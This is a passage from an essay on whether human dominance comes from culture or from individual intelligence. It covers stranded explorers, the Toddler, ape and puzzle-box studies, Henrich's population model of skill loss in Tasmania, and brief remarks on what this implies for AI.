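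Levy (2016) writes in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, a philosophy paper about culture and AI, that local people then gave the explorers cakes made from a plant called nardoo. The explorers did not want to depend on people they considered inferior, so they refused further help and gathered nardoo themselves. They ground it and mixed it with water, as they had seen others do, but did not roast it first. Levy's account is a little too simple, since Wills wrote in his journal that he accepted food from the Yandruwandha. Burke and Wills died around the end of June. King went to live with the Yandruwandha, who fed him, and a search party found him alive in September.

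Nardoo is a fern, and its edible "seeds" are hard cases full of spores. They contain thiaminase, an enzyme that breaks down thiamine (vitamin B1). The body stores very little thiamine, which it needs to get energy from carbohydrates. A person living on badly prepared nardoo can feel full while developing beriberi, a deficiency disease that weakens the legs and can damage the heart. Roasting probably destroys some of the enzyme. Other descriptions of the local method include washing the flour and baking it in ashes, and it is unclear which step matters most.

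A poison this slow is hard to discover by intelligence, because one meal does no obvious harm. The same is true of bitter manioc, a root crop that contains cyanide. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* notes that amounts too small to taste can cause serious harm over time. The traditional recipe for manioc protects people who do not know why it works, as the Fijian food taboos do.

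It is uncertain whether thiamine deficiency killed Burke and Wills. Their weakness fits both beriberi and starvation, and scurvy may have contributed. A fourth man, Charles Gray, had died before they began living on nardoo, so the journey had already brought them close to death. Levy says the nardoo probably hastened their deaths, and the evidence supports little more than that. King's survival does not settle the matter, because the Yandruwandha gave him food and company as well as properly prepared nardoo. He benefited from their cooperation and not just their knowledge.

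### How far the cases can be trusted

People who write about culture choose these stories because they are striking. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, a paper on theories of cultural evolution, treats Burke's expedition as one of these writers' "motivational narratives". Boyd and colleagues say the explorer experiment has happened many times, but they do not count how many parties lived and how many died. A fair test would need a list of every stranded party, with its size, health and supplies, and whether it received help. The stories show that clever and organised people can fail because they lack local knowledge, but without such a list we cannot tell how often they do.

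Illness may also explain Franklin's losses, and for years a leading theory was that lead from tinned food had poisoned the crews. Swanston, Varney and colleagues (2018) tested this theory in *Franklin expedition lead exposure* by comparing the bones of men who died in the first winter with those of men who lived about two years longer. If the ships' food or water had been poisoning them, the men who died later should have had more lead in their bones, but the pattern was similar in both groups. Sailors buried in a naval cemetery in Antigua also had comparable levels. Lead was therefore probably not decisive in the loss of Franklin's crews.

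Scurvy, which comes from a lack of vitamin C, is harder to rule out. Swanston and colleagues report no sign of it in the crew's bones, but scurvy leaves signs in bone only if the person has begun to recover. European whalers in the Arctic also lived on preserved food, and *Skeletons in the permafrost* found signs of scurvy in 18 of 19 whalers buried on Svalbard. If scurvy weakened Franklin's men, that would support the argument about knowledge, because the Inuit prevented scurvy by eating fresh meat. Tuberculosis, which some researchers suspect, would instead be an alternative explanation.

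The size of the expedition weakens the comparison further. In April 1831 the Inuit supplied the Rosses with 250 pounds of fish, enough fresh food to last the whole crew 14 days but Crozier's 105 men only about three. Bayne also points out that Crozier had no interpreter and led his men along the island's western and southern coasts, where there was little game and Inuit came only in small sealing parties. Amundsen's harbour was much better placed. The coast where Franklin's men were starving was hardly rich in animals, although Boyd and colleagues describe the island that way.

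Inuit witnesses later confirmed that little help was possible. A woman named Ahlangyah said that her party had camped for five days beside ten of the white men and given them seals (Canadian Mysteries' *Ahlangyah tells Schwatka of seeing Franklin's men alive and dead*). Others met Crozier, who tried to explain that the ice had destroyed his ship and that his men were dying, but they fully understood him only afterwards. They recalled moving inland, suspecting that they were leaving starving men behind (Canadian Mysteries' *Hall visits with Inuit*). Local knowledge did not guarantee food either. A search party that visited the region some thirty years later met a hungry Inuit group in which an old man had starved to death a month before (Explorion's *Native Witnesses*).

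The two years available for learning were also less useful than they sound, because until April 1848 the men lived on ships far from shore, with stored food and little reason to practise hunting seals. By the time they needed the skill, many were probably too weak to learn it. The deaths are therefore weaker evidence than Boyd and colleagues suggest. The list of Arctic skills is better evidence, because even a healthy crew of seven could not have worked out the clothing, lamps, houses and hunting methods before the first winter killed them.

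Another objection is that someone had to enter each of these places first, with nobody there to teach them. People of tropical origin had reached the Arctic Ocean by about 30,000 years ago. *Cultural evolution* (2015), a handbook chapter, raises the question of how this fits with the helplessness of modern explorers. The usual answer is that the first people, unlike Franklin, moved gradually from slightly warmer places, bringing clothes and weapons that nearly worked, and had generations to improve them. The ancestors of the Netsilik, for example, came east from Alaska with harpoons and skin boats they already knew how to use.

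Intelligence still matters under this answer, since somebody had to think of the improvements or at least notice them. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, had people and computer programs design virtual tools. Human reasoning contributed a lot to the innovations, but groups produced more complex tools than any isolated person could in the same time. The first settlers are therefore a good objection to the view that intelligence hardly matters, but they don't show that one clever person, or one ship's crew, could have managed without predecessors.

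### People who survived alone

A woman from San Nicolas, an island off southern California, stayed behind when a ship took the rest of her people to the mainland in 1835. Hunters found her there in 1853, in good health and wearing a dress of cormorant feathers. A son may have lived with her for part of that time, but she probably spent many years alone. She had grown up on the island, so she already knew how to find food and make clothes. Her survival shows that a person can live without cooperation for a long time if she has first learned enough from others.

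Ada Blackjack, an Iñupiat seamstress from Alaska, had learned much less of what she needed. In 1921 she went with four men to Wrangel Island, north of Siberia, on an expedition organised by the explorer Vilhjalmur Stefansson. Castaways from another of his expeditions had suffered badly there in 1914. According to a Stefansson manuscript on FromThePage, one of the castaways, Hadley, believed they could have "had a picnic" for a year or more if they'd had a walrus-hunting boat and let only their best hunters shoot.

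In January 1923 three of Blackjack's companions left to get help and disappeared. She nursed the fourth, who had scurvy, until he died that summer, and was then alone for about two months before a ship arrived. She could sew skins, but missionaries had largely raised her in the town of Nome, and she had not learned to hunt or trap. On the island she taught herself to catch foxes and shoot seals. She is the best example in this section of what individual intelligence can do, though she relied on rifles and steel traps that she could not have made.

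## Tests of children, apes and bees

Franklin's men and Ada Blackjack all had human brains, so their stories cannot show what makes human brains so good at learning from others. Humans might have a special talent for social learning, or a higher general intelligence that helps with every kind of learning. The answer matters for the second-species argument. If humans dominate through culture but can absorb it only because they are more intelligent than other animals, intelligence is still a large part of the explanation. Psychologists have tried to find out which is true by giving the same problems to young children and other animals.

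### Toddlers and apes

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The apes lived in sanctuaries. The chimpanzees averaged ten years old and the orangutans six.

Ten of the tasks were about objects. For example, participants had to keep track of a hidden reward as it changed places, choose the larger of two amounts, or use a stick to get something out of reach. The other six were about people, and included solving a problem after watching a demonstration, following someone's gaze, and working out what a person was trying and failing to do. These were the percentages of correct responses:

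| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding gaze and intentions | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Herrmann and colleagues compared two hypotheses. According to the general intelligence hypothesis, a brain three times the size of an ape's improves memory, learning and inference together, so children should lead apes by about as much on physical tasks as on social ones. According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, humans evolved special skills for communicating with others and learning from them, and children use these skills to acquire most of what later sets them apart. At some age, children should therefore be no better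 than apes at physical tasks but already much better at social ones. If the children had been well ahead on both kinds of task, general intelligence could have explained their social lead. The tie on physical tasks is therefore the main evidence for a specialised ability to learn from others.

But the tie depends partly on one task. Each participant had a single try at using the stick, and 23 per cent of the children succeeded, against 74 per cent of the chimpanzees. Without that task, the children's physical average would be about 73 per cent and the chimpanzees' would still be 68. The children also did better on the three tasks in which they had to infer a cause before acting, such as finding a reward by the noise it makes. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that humans may be specialised for understanding causes that nobody can see, such as other people's thoughts. That would fit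 Pinker's cognitive niche at least as well as it would fit a talent for social learning.

It is also unclear how much the physical tasks reveal about general intelligence. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (*Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, 2012) gave the same tasks to 18 macaques and baboons, and their results were largely comparable to those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports similar results for ravens. If toddlers, chimpanzees, monkeys and ravens all do about equally well with objects, the tests may be too coarse to detect some differences, although they did detect one between chimpanzees and orangutans.

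Critics argue that such comparisons favour children. According to *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, the apes and children in these studies usually also differ in their surroundings, their preparation for the tasks and their age at testing, so researchers cannot attribute the results to species alone. Herrmann and colleagues avoided some of these problems. The children, like some of the apes, sat behind a plexiglass window, and the apes were bolder than the children with unfamiliar people and objects. But each child had a parent in the room, and every experimenter was human. Using human experimenters probably matters most for the social tasks, since a child following someone's gaze is watching a member of its own species.

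Herrmann and colleagues reply that in earlier studies with the same social tasks, it made no significant difference whether the partner was human or a member of the animal's own species. They add that dogs do worse than chimpanzees with objects but better with people. But dogs evolved to live with humans, so this could equally mean that the social tasks partly measure how well an animal understands humans in particular. According to *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*, a review of the dispute, the primatologist Christophe Boesch complained of a more general double standard, in which researchers ask for proof that animals acquire their customs by imitation or teaching but take this for granted in humans. *Assessing the Validity of Ape-Human Comparisons* (2008), a reply to Boesch, maintains that researchers can make valid comparisons if they are careful enough.

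The children's age is another limitation. Herrmann and colleagues tested toddlers because schooling and writing would have affected older children's scores. But a two-year-old's brain is far from mature, and a human advantage in general intelligence might appear only later, when it is hard to distinguish from the effects of culture. The scores are good evidence that human social skills develop early, but they don't show that humans and apes have equal general intelligence.

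### A puzzle box with three stages

Many animals learn from each other, but few seem to build on what they learn. To investigate why, Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012) used a three-stage puzzle box in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*. Sliding a door revealed a small reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further, to a better reward, and turning a dial let it slide to the best one. The animals got carrot, apple and then grapes, while the children got increasingly attractive stickers.

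The researchers gave the box to groups, so that the rest could copy anyone who solved a stage. After 30 hours, one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage and four others had reached the second. Adding trained demonstrators to other groups of chimpanzees did not help much. No capuchin monkey reached the third stage in 53 hours. Of 35 children aged three and four, 15 reached it within two and a half hours.

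The children taught each other, with instructions such as "push that button there", and gave each other stickers 215 times. The researchers saw no teaching or gifts among the animals. Every child who reached the third stage had been taught, had been given stickers, or had mostly copied others, and none of the 11 children without such support got that far. Dean and colleagues concluded that cumulative culture requires teaching, imitation and generosity. They doubted that cleverness could explain the pattern, because being clever might lead a child to imitate more but would not make other children teach it or give it stickers.

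The primatologist Victoria Horner was sceptical about the gifts and asked whether children would be "so easy-going" if they were working for candy (quoted in National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*). She also thought cumulative culture might exist in chimpanzees but be extremely rare.

A more serious problem was that nobody had tried the box on children working alone. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020) did so in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, giving 35 children of about the same age at most 20 minutes each. Nine of them reached the third stage with nobody to copy, compared with 15 in groups, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The difference was clearer at the first stage, which 19 of the children working alone never solved, compared with 8 in groups. Reindl and colleagues suggest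 that company may simply have made children keener to try.

Nine children working alone did in 20 minutes what only one of 33 chimpanzees did in 30 hours with companions to watch. This suggests that the children were better at solving the problem individually, as well as at sharing solutions. But culture had already helped them. English four-year-olds have seen plenty of buttons and dials, and the experimenter told them the box contained three kinds of stickers, each better than the last.

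Reindl and colleagues also note that some researchers use "cumulative culture" more loosely, for any skill that improves through repeated innovation and copying. The puzzle box meets that standard, but one child can work out its solution, which is not true of the Inuit methods of surviving an Arctic winter.

### Copying needless steps

Children sometimes copy more faithfully than is useful. *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005) reports an experiment in which a person used a tool to get a reward out of a box, and some of the person's actions were unnecessary. When the box was opaque, chimpanzees copied all of the actions. When it was clear, they could see which actions had no effect and tended to skip them. Children aged three and four copied the unnecessary actions even when the box was clear.

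Psychologists call this over-imitation. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports that it occurs in adults and in different cultures, but researchers have found no evidence of it in chimpanzees, bonobos or orangutans. People don't do it only to please an experimenter. In *Social Learning in the Real-World* (2016), Whiten, Allan and colleagues disguised a puzzle box as an exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo and had someone pose as a visitor and open it. Most of the children and most of the adults who watched copied every needless action, without knowing they were in an experiment.

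The chimpanzees' behaviour with the clear box looks more intelligent, but over-imitation can preserve recipes such as the one for manioc. A person who dropped every step without a visible purpose would soon stop preparing it properly. Over-imitation may also have social purposes, as when people clink glasses before a drink, which has no practical use.

Copying alone would leave a technique as it was, so people also have to recognise improvements. In *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children* (2022), Davis, Rawlings and colleagues studied 167 American children aged three to five. Most of those who had first learned an inefficient way to open a puzzle box switched when they saw a better way, whereas chimpanzees in earlier studies had not. The researchers connect this switching with cognitive flexibility, which is useful for much more than learning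 from others.

### Information capacity

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, argue that the human brain can store more information than the brains of other primates, and can pass more of it between its parts in a given time. They think a genetic increase in this general capacity is enough to explain language, reasoning, complex tools and social learning, so they reject the idea of a special talent for social learning.

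Part of their evidence is that other animals partly succeed at nearly everything theorists have called uniquely human. Some animals imitate, teach, use tools and understand simple sentences, but with fewer steps and less variety. For example, chimpanzees use about 20 different tools, but animals rarely use one tool to make another.

Humans also learn faster on tasks that have nothing to do with other people. One task is to find food under the odd one out of three objects. Monkeys needed 3,508 trials to reach 90 per cent accuracy and chimpanzees 2,208, but children aged three to five needed about 203. Humans took 30 trials to learn to tell sequences apart with 90 per cent accuracy, and macaques took 400. In a test of memory for a series of locations, baboons consistently beat chance only with three or four items, while humans did so with up to six.

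Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that small increases in memory can produce entirely new abilities. For example, a learner that remembers only three letters of ABAB cannot notice that AB repeats. A simple rule can describe the longer sequence *abbabbabb*, which is made by pairing two *b*s, putting an *a* in front, and doing this three times. In their simulations, learners looked for rules shorter than the sequences they had seen. Learners that could hold fewer than four or five items found hardly any, because sequences that short are usually no longer than the rules that would produce them.

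Cantlon and Piantadosi also cite a mathematical result about computers. If a computer's working memory grows more slowly than log(log *n*), where *n* is the length of its input, it can recognise only patterns that a machine with a fixed amount of memory could recognise. It could not, for instance, check sentences nested inside other sentences to unlimited depth. The result shows that more of the same resource can sometimes make a new kind of task possible, although brains are not idealised machines of this kind. They see something similar in AI, where large general-purpose networks overtook programs with built-in knowledge of chess or speech.

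Social learning also needs mental capacity, because a person watching a demonstration has to take in the steps at someone else's pace. In one project, a child and a bonobo had similar language training from the age of three months. Researchers followed them for nine months when they were about two. The child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 meaningful units, such as words and word endings, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. The bonobo understood much more than he produced, and could distinguish a request to put water in the Coke from one to put Coke in the water. He had trouble with longer requests, such as to give someone both the peas and the sweet potatoes.

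Even understanding other minds may depend on general cognitive capacity. Children under about five usually fail tests in which they must predict what someone with a false belief will do. Cantlon and Piantadosi report that the ability to combine several relations at once explains 80 per cent of the age-related variation in scores on such tests among three- to five-year-olds.

The theory could also explain why toddlers and chimpanzees tied. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite the view that apes can do whatever human children can do until the children are about three, when something changes. They attribute the change to growing capacity. If they are right, Herrmann and colleagues tested children shortly before a general advantage appears.

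But this explanation does not fit the social scores well. At two and a half, the children were no better than chimpanzees at remembering where a reward was, yet after a demonstration they solved 86 per cent of the problems and the chimpanzees solved 10 per cent. A later increase in capacity cannot explain a lead the children already had. Cantlon and Piantadosi accept that humans have inborn social biases, but think these matter little because they mainly determine how often children encounter things to learn. The toddlers' scores suggest that the biases matter more than that, or that a year of using language had already helped the children a lot.

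Measuring capacity directly would help, but Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that this is difficult. Many of the human scores also come from adults, whose language and education may have improved their memory. Humans do not have the same advantage on every test, since chimpanzees who practised for a year could recall the positions of five briefly flashed numerals about as well as people. Researchers have rarely compared how fast a species learns alone with how fast it learns from others. One study that did is *Capuchin monkeys learn to use information equally well from individual exploration and social demonstration*. For those monkeys, at least, learning from others was not unusually difficult.

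### What bees and chimpanzees learned from others

Two experiments published in March 2024 tested whether animals can learn from others what they fail to invent. For *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) built a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab aside before it could push a red tab and reach sugar water. Pushing the blue tab brought no reward. The researchers gave three colonies closed boxes for three hours a day, two colonies for 12 days and the third for 24, and no bee opened a box.

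The researchers then trained demonstrators, which took about two days per bee and worked only when they temporarily rewarded the first push. They paired untrained bees with these demonstrators for up to 13.3 hours, and 5 of 15 learned to open the box. All five successful bees had demonstrators that squeezed past the tabs in one movement. None of the five bees whose demonstrators used two separate pushes succeeded. The sample is small, but it shows that even an insect can learn from another a sequence it is very unlikely to discover alone.

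van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, worked with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a Zambian sanctuary. Their machine gave out peanuts if a chimpanzee fetched a wooden ball, pulled out a drawer, held it open, put the ball in and pushed the drawer back. In three months, with about 75 balls always lying nearby, no chimpanzee worked this out. Both groups did manage to break the lid off once and eat the peanuts, so they were certainly interested. (A theft later destroyed much of the video from this stage, so for many of the failed attempts there is only the researchers' word.)

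The researchers then taught one female in each group and let the others watch during 39 two-hour sessions. Fourteen of the others learned to use the machine, all after seeing at least nine successful operations. In a statistical analysis, who had watched whom predicted the order in which they learned. Most of the chimpanzees who watched did not learn, including one named Renate, who saw 406 successful operations and never used the machine.

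Chimpanzees don't always learn from demonstrations. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools* reports that four chimpanzees at the same sanctuary failed to learn this under six conditions. The other 14 chimpanzees' success is still evidence against the claim that only humans can learn from others what they do not invent themselves. Failing to invent something in three months does not prove that chimpanzees never could, but that caveat applies to most human inventions too.

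In both experiments, humans designed the solution and trained the first animal to use it. Wild bees and chimpanzees have no such help, so copying can preserve only what some animal has already discovered. Bumblebees also show that the ability to copy brings little power by itself. If social learning explains human dominance, the reason must be the speed, range or complexity of human social learning, all of which might depend on general capacity.

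### Open-ended culture

Some animals also accumulate cultural changes. *What makes human culture unique?* (ASU News, 2024) reports that humpback whale songs spread between groups and become more complex over time. Homing pigeons found better routes when researchers repeatedly replaced one member of a pair with a newcomer. *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (Morgan and Feldman, 2024) concludes that neither accumulation nor accurate copying is unique to humans, so neither is likely to explain why human culture is so powerful. Morgan and Feldman propose that human culture is distinctive because it is open-ended.

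A pigeon's route can improve only until it is direct, but computers can keep improving and make other inventions possible. The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?* contrasts animal cultures, which affect a few important behaviours such as courtship and feeding, with human cultures, which cover a constantly growing range of activities. The idea predates 2024, since Reindl and colleagues had already mentioned earlier suggestions that open-endedness might distinguish human culture from that of other animals.

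Open-endedness describes the growth of human power better than accumulation. A species whose culture affects only its songs gains no control over other species, however complex the songs become. But the proposal doesn't settle the dispute about intelligence, because it doesn't explain why human culture is open-ended. Cantlon and Piantadosi's theory suggests an answer, though they don't apply it to this question. A mind that can hold more steps at once can combine old techniques into new ones, such as using one tool to make another. Language and teaching may be just as important, and larger populations have more people to try new combinations.

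### Is absorbing culture a form of individual intelligence?

The ability to absorb culture is a property of individuals, and it is reasonable to count it as part of their intelligence. The child and the bonobo had similar training, so most of the difference in what they learned probably came from their own minds. Renate also had plenty of opportunity to learn from others but could not use it. A Netsilik hunter's knowledge of seals, by contrast, is not part of his individual intelligence, because he got it from other people.

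It is less clear whether people use the same ability to solve problems alone. The toddlers' scores suggest that humans have some early, specialised social skills, while the later differences in memory and learning speed suggest a general advantage. The social skills and the general advantage may also have evolved together. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared zoo-living Sumatran orangutans, whose species is sociable in the wild, with Bornean orangutans, which are more solitary. The Sumatrans were better at solving problems. This fits the hypothesis that a species with more opportunities to learn from others also evolves to be better at learning alone. An entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls cognition only "weakly decomposable", since abilities arise from parts that interact. If so, it may not be possible to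 separate social learning precisely from the rest of intelligence.

This helps the second-species argument in one respect. Its defenders can accept that human power comes from culture and still say that humans have culture because their minds are superior. Henrich comes close to agreeing. According to Harvard Magazine, he suggests that being smart may be largely the ability to draw on collective intelligence. But if intelligence gives people power mainly by letting them absorb what others know, their power also depends on how much there is to absorb, which was far less in the Stone Age than it is now.

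If this ability comes from general capacity, an AI with more capacity than a human would probably be better at absorbing human knowledge too. But if it depends on specialised social skills, an AI could reason better than any human and still be poor at learning what people know but have never written down.

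## Tasmania and the effect of population size on technology

Henrich argues that how much a population knows depends on how many people learn from each other. In his view, a small population tends to lose difficult skills even if its members are as intelligent as anyone else. Tasmania is his best-known and most disputed example.

### How the toolkit shrank

People walked to Tasmania about 34,000 years ago, when a land bridge connected it to Australia. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago the rising sea flooded the bridge, leaving a strait that is now about 200 kilometres wide. After that, the islanders had no known contact with anyone else until Europeans began arriving.

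In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) estimates that the Tasmanian toolkit had about 24 items at that time. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes. Tasmanian men hunted and fought with one-piece spears, throwing clubs and rocks. In cold weather, mainlanders wore snug possum-skin cloaks, while Tasmanians slung wallaby skins over their shoulders and greased their exposed skin.

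The islanders' ancestors had some of the tools that the islanders later lacked. Bone tools in Tasmania date back at least 18,000 years. At Rocky Cape, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen by 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the archaeological record about 3,500 years ago, and fish bones disappear at around the same time. When Europeans later offered them fish, the Tasmanians refused it with disgust.

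Stone tools became smaller and finer, and people made them from materials that came from further away. Henrich therefore had to explain how the same population could lose one skill while improving another.

### The model

Suppose *N* people each have some skill, *z*, at making nets, and everyone in the next generation tries to copy the best net-maker. Copying is imperfect, so a typical learner ends up worse than the best net-maker by an amount *α*. But learners also differ from each other because of luck, mistakes and experiments, and *β* measures how widely their skills vary. Occasionally, a learner becomes better than the person they copied.

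Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, which has one peak and a long tail on the high side. Its average is 0.577*β* above its peak. If the best net-maker has skill *z*ₕ, the next generation's skills peak at *z*ₕ − *α*, so their average is *z*ₕ − *α* + 0.577*β*.

We also need to know how far the best person is above the average of their own generation. In a Gumbel distribution with its peak at *m*, the chance that one person's skill is below *x* is exp(−e^(−(*x* − *m*)/*β*)). The chance that all *N* people are below *x* is that probability raised to the power *N*, which gives the same formula with *m* replaced by *m* + *β* ln *N*, where ln is the natural logarithm. The best of *N* people is therefore, on average, *β* ln *N* above the average person.

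To get from the average of one generation to the average of the next, we go up by *β* ln *N* to reach the best person, down by *α*, and up again by 0.577*β*. The change in average skill is

Δ*z* = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*).

Skill holds steady when Δ*z* is zero, which happens when *N* = e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577). With fewer learners, each generation is less skilled than the last.

For example, if *β* is 1 and *α* is 7, only about one learner in 1,100 will match the person they copy. Yet about 616 learners are enough to keep the skill steady, because a rare lucky learner can do much better than the person they copy. If *α* is 3.5, about 19 learners are enough. The table also shows what happens if the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000.

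| *α* (with *β* = 1) | Learners needed | Change per generation, 4,000 learners | Change per generation, 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 19 | +5.4 | +4.0 |
| 7 | 616 | +1.9 | +0.5 |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.9 | −0.5 |

The fall in population slows improvement in the two easier skills but reverses it in the hardest. Henrich uses this to explain why Tasmanian stone tools improved while bone tools declined. He also thinks it explains why useful skills did not come back. A clever individual could reinvent a fishing net, but with too few learners, the copies would get worse until the net disappeared again.

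### Exchanging intelligence for numbers

According to Henrich, *α* and *β* depend on both the task and the minds of the people learning it. A species with better memory or better understanding of causes would probably have a smaller *α* for the same net. A species whose members experiment more would have a larger *β*. *N*, the population size, is a property of the group. The equation therefore includes both individual intelligence and population size, and an increase in one can make up for a shortage of the other.

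If better minds cut *α* from 7 to 3.5, 19 people can maintain a skill that previously took 616. Doubling *β* to 2 while *α* stays at 7 has the same effect. Making up for worse minds takes many more people, because with *β* at 1, each extra unit of *α* multiplies the number of learners needed by about 2.7. If chimpanzees had an *α* of 15 for some skill, they would need about 1.8 million learners to keep it, far more chimpanzees than are alive. Computer files copy almost perfectly, so AI systems that share skills as files could have an *α* close to zero.

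Henrich assumes that all human groups have the same cognitive abilities, so that only *N* differs between Tasmania and the mainland. That is reasonable when comparing people with people. But because he makes this assumption, even if he is right about Tasmania, he has not shown that individual intelligence is unimportant to the difference between humans and other animals. We also can't use the equation to separate the contributions of intelligence and population size, because it multiplies *β* by ln *N*, like the two factors in the tiger example.

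### What the Tasmanians lost

Archaeologists dispute how much technology Tasmanians lost. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) accept only one definite loss, bone points. These were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. After giving them up, Tasmanians still wove baskets and built waterproof shelters, which are harder to make. If Henrich's theory were right, they should have lost the harder skills first.

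Bone tools may have been part of a larger set of skills. Wear on the old tools suggests that people used some of them to make warm clothing, so the tools and the clothing may have disappeared together. But this is an inference, and researchers disagree even about things that Europeans saw. Vaesen and colleagues list seaworthy bark canoes among the complex Tasmanian products, whereas Henrich describes crude rafts that women pulled along while swimming in cold water.

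The evidence about fish is also uncertain. Everett Bassett has suggested that the old fish bones came from the stomachs of seals that people butchered. Henrich replies that seal bones continue in the record after fish bones stop. He adds that if Tasmanians never fished, their failure to start would be just as puzzling, because they lived on an island with a cool climate. That may be true, but if they never fished, they did not lose the skill.

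The archaeologist Rhys Jones, whose excavations supplied much of Henrich's evidence, also claimed that Tasmanians had forgotten how to make fire. In *The polemics of making fire in Tasmania*, the historian Rebe Taylor (2008) points out that Jones had archaeological evidence for what he wrote about fish but none for this claim. Henrich mentions it only in a note and calls it uncertain.

Tasmanians may have needed fewer tools. The anthropologist Dwight Read (2006), in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, argues that their tools were sufficient for what they did, and that people more often drop a skill because they have changed how they get food. Henrich's best reply is a comparison with Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America. It is ten degrees further south than southern Tasmania and has similar vegetation and animals to hunt, yet its people had bows, barbed spears, seal nets, sewn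 clothes and proper canoes. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. Their population was at least twice as large as Tasmania's, and they exchanged techniques with larger groups to the north.

He also cites a comparison of 23 foraging societies in which the Tasmanians and the Tiwi tied for the simplest food-getting technology. The Tiwi were about 5,500 people living on two islands off northern Australia, with little contact with the mainland. This is weaker support than it looks, because tropical foragers in the same comparison had simpler technology on average than temperate foragers, so climate may partly explain the Tiwi result.

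The population figures are rough too. Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact, halves it because men and women learned different skills, and leaves out children and older people, which gives 800 to 1,000 learners. Henrich (2006), in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*, offers evidence that these people were in touch with each other, such as the quick spread of hunting with dogs across the island after Europeans brought them, and stone from one quarry found at sites 80 kilometres away. But the theory also requires that Tasmanians had learned from many mainlanders before the flood, and evidence about links within the island cannot establish that.

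### How the account portrays Tasmanians

Critics have moral as well as scientific reasons to be wary of this story. In *The First Stone and the Last Tasmanian*, Taylor (2016) examines how Edward Tylor and Henry Ling Roth, two founders of British anthropology, promoted the connected ideas between 1890 and 1905 that Tasmanian Aboriginal people represented the earliest stage of human culture and that they were extinct. In fact, their descendants live in Tasmania today. In the 1970s Jones was still writing of a "slow strangulation of the mind".

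Henrich rejects that phrase. In his model, a society can lose technology without anybody's mind being inferior, and skills can improve as well as decline. But he still calls the Tasmanian losses "maladaptive" and ranks societies by their tools, which leaves out knowledge kept in other forms. Vaesen and colleagues note that Tasmanians passed on much of their knowledge through songs, dances and stories, many of which must have been harder to learn than making a bone point.

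The count may also be too low. It relies heavily on European records, including the journals George Augustus Robinson kept between 1829 and 1834. By then violence and disease had killed a large part of the population, so some skills could have disappeared shortly before he arrived.

Tasmania is therefore a poor test of whether small populations lose technology. The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are a clearer case. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older people in this isolated group, and the survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks, bows or fish spears. They went without these things until about 1862, when Inuit from around Baffin Island visited and taught them again. They were presumably as intelligent as their grandparents and had every reason to want a kayak. However, they lost this knowledge because the experts died suddenly, not through the slow decline in Henrich's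 model.

### Ten societies in Oceania

In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd looked for the effect in ten island societies that all fished and farmed. They counted the types of tool each society used to get food from the sea. Islands suit this kind of study because it is fairly clear who belongs to the population. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 types of tool, while Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. Across all ten, a society with twice the population tended to have roughly 20 per cent more types.

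The relationship is far from exact. The Trobriand Islands had 8,000 people and only 19 tool types, while Yap had fewer than 5,000 people and 43 types. Contact with other islands may explain some of this, since four of the five high-contact societies, all but the Trobriands, had more types than expected for their population. Causation may also run the other way, because better fishing tools could have allowed an island to feed more people.

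Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one other explanation. Only two, Kline and Boyd's and a study of 45 food-producing societies on several continents, supported an effect of population size. Four of the others found that technology varied only with environmental risk. In theory, people need more elaborate tools where food is less reliable. More generally, Fogarty and colleagues (2017) report that theoretical models often support population as the explanation, whereas statistical studies often support the environment.

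Vaesen and colleagues also think specialisation could explain the two positive results. A blacksmith in a large society has more time to practise and so can master harder techniques, even with only a few other blacksmiths to copy.

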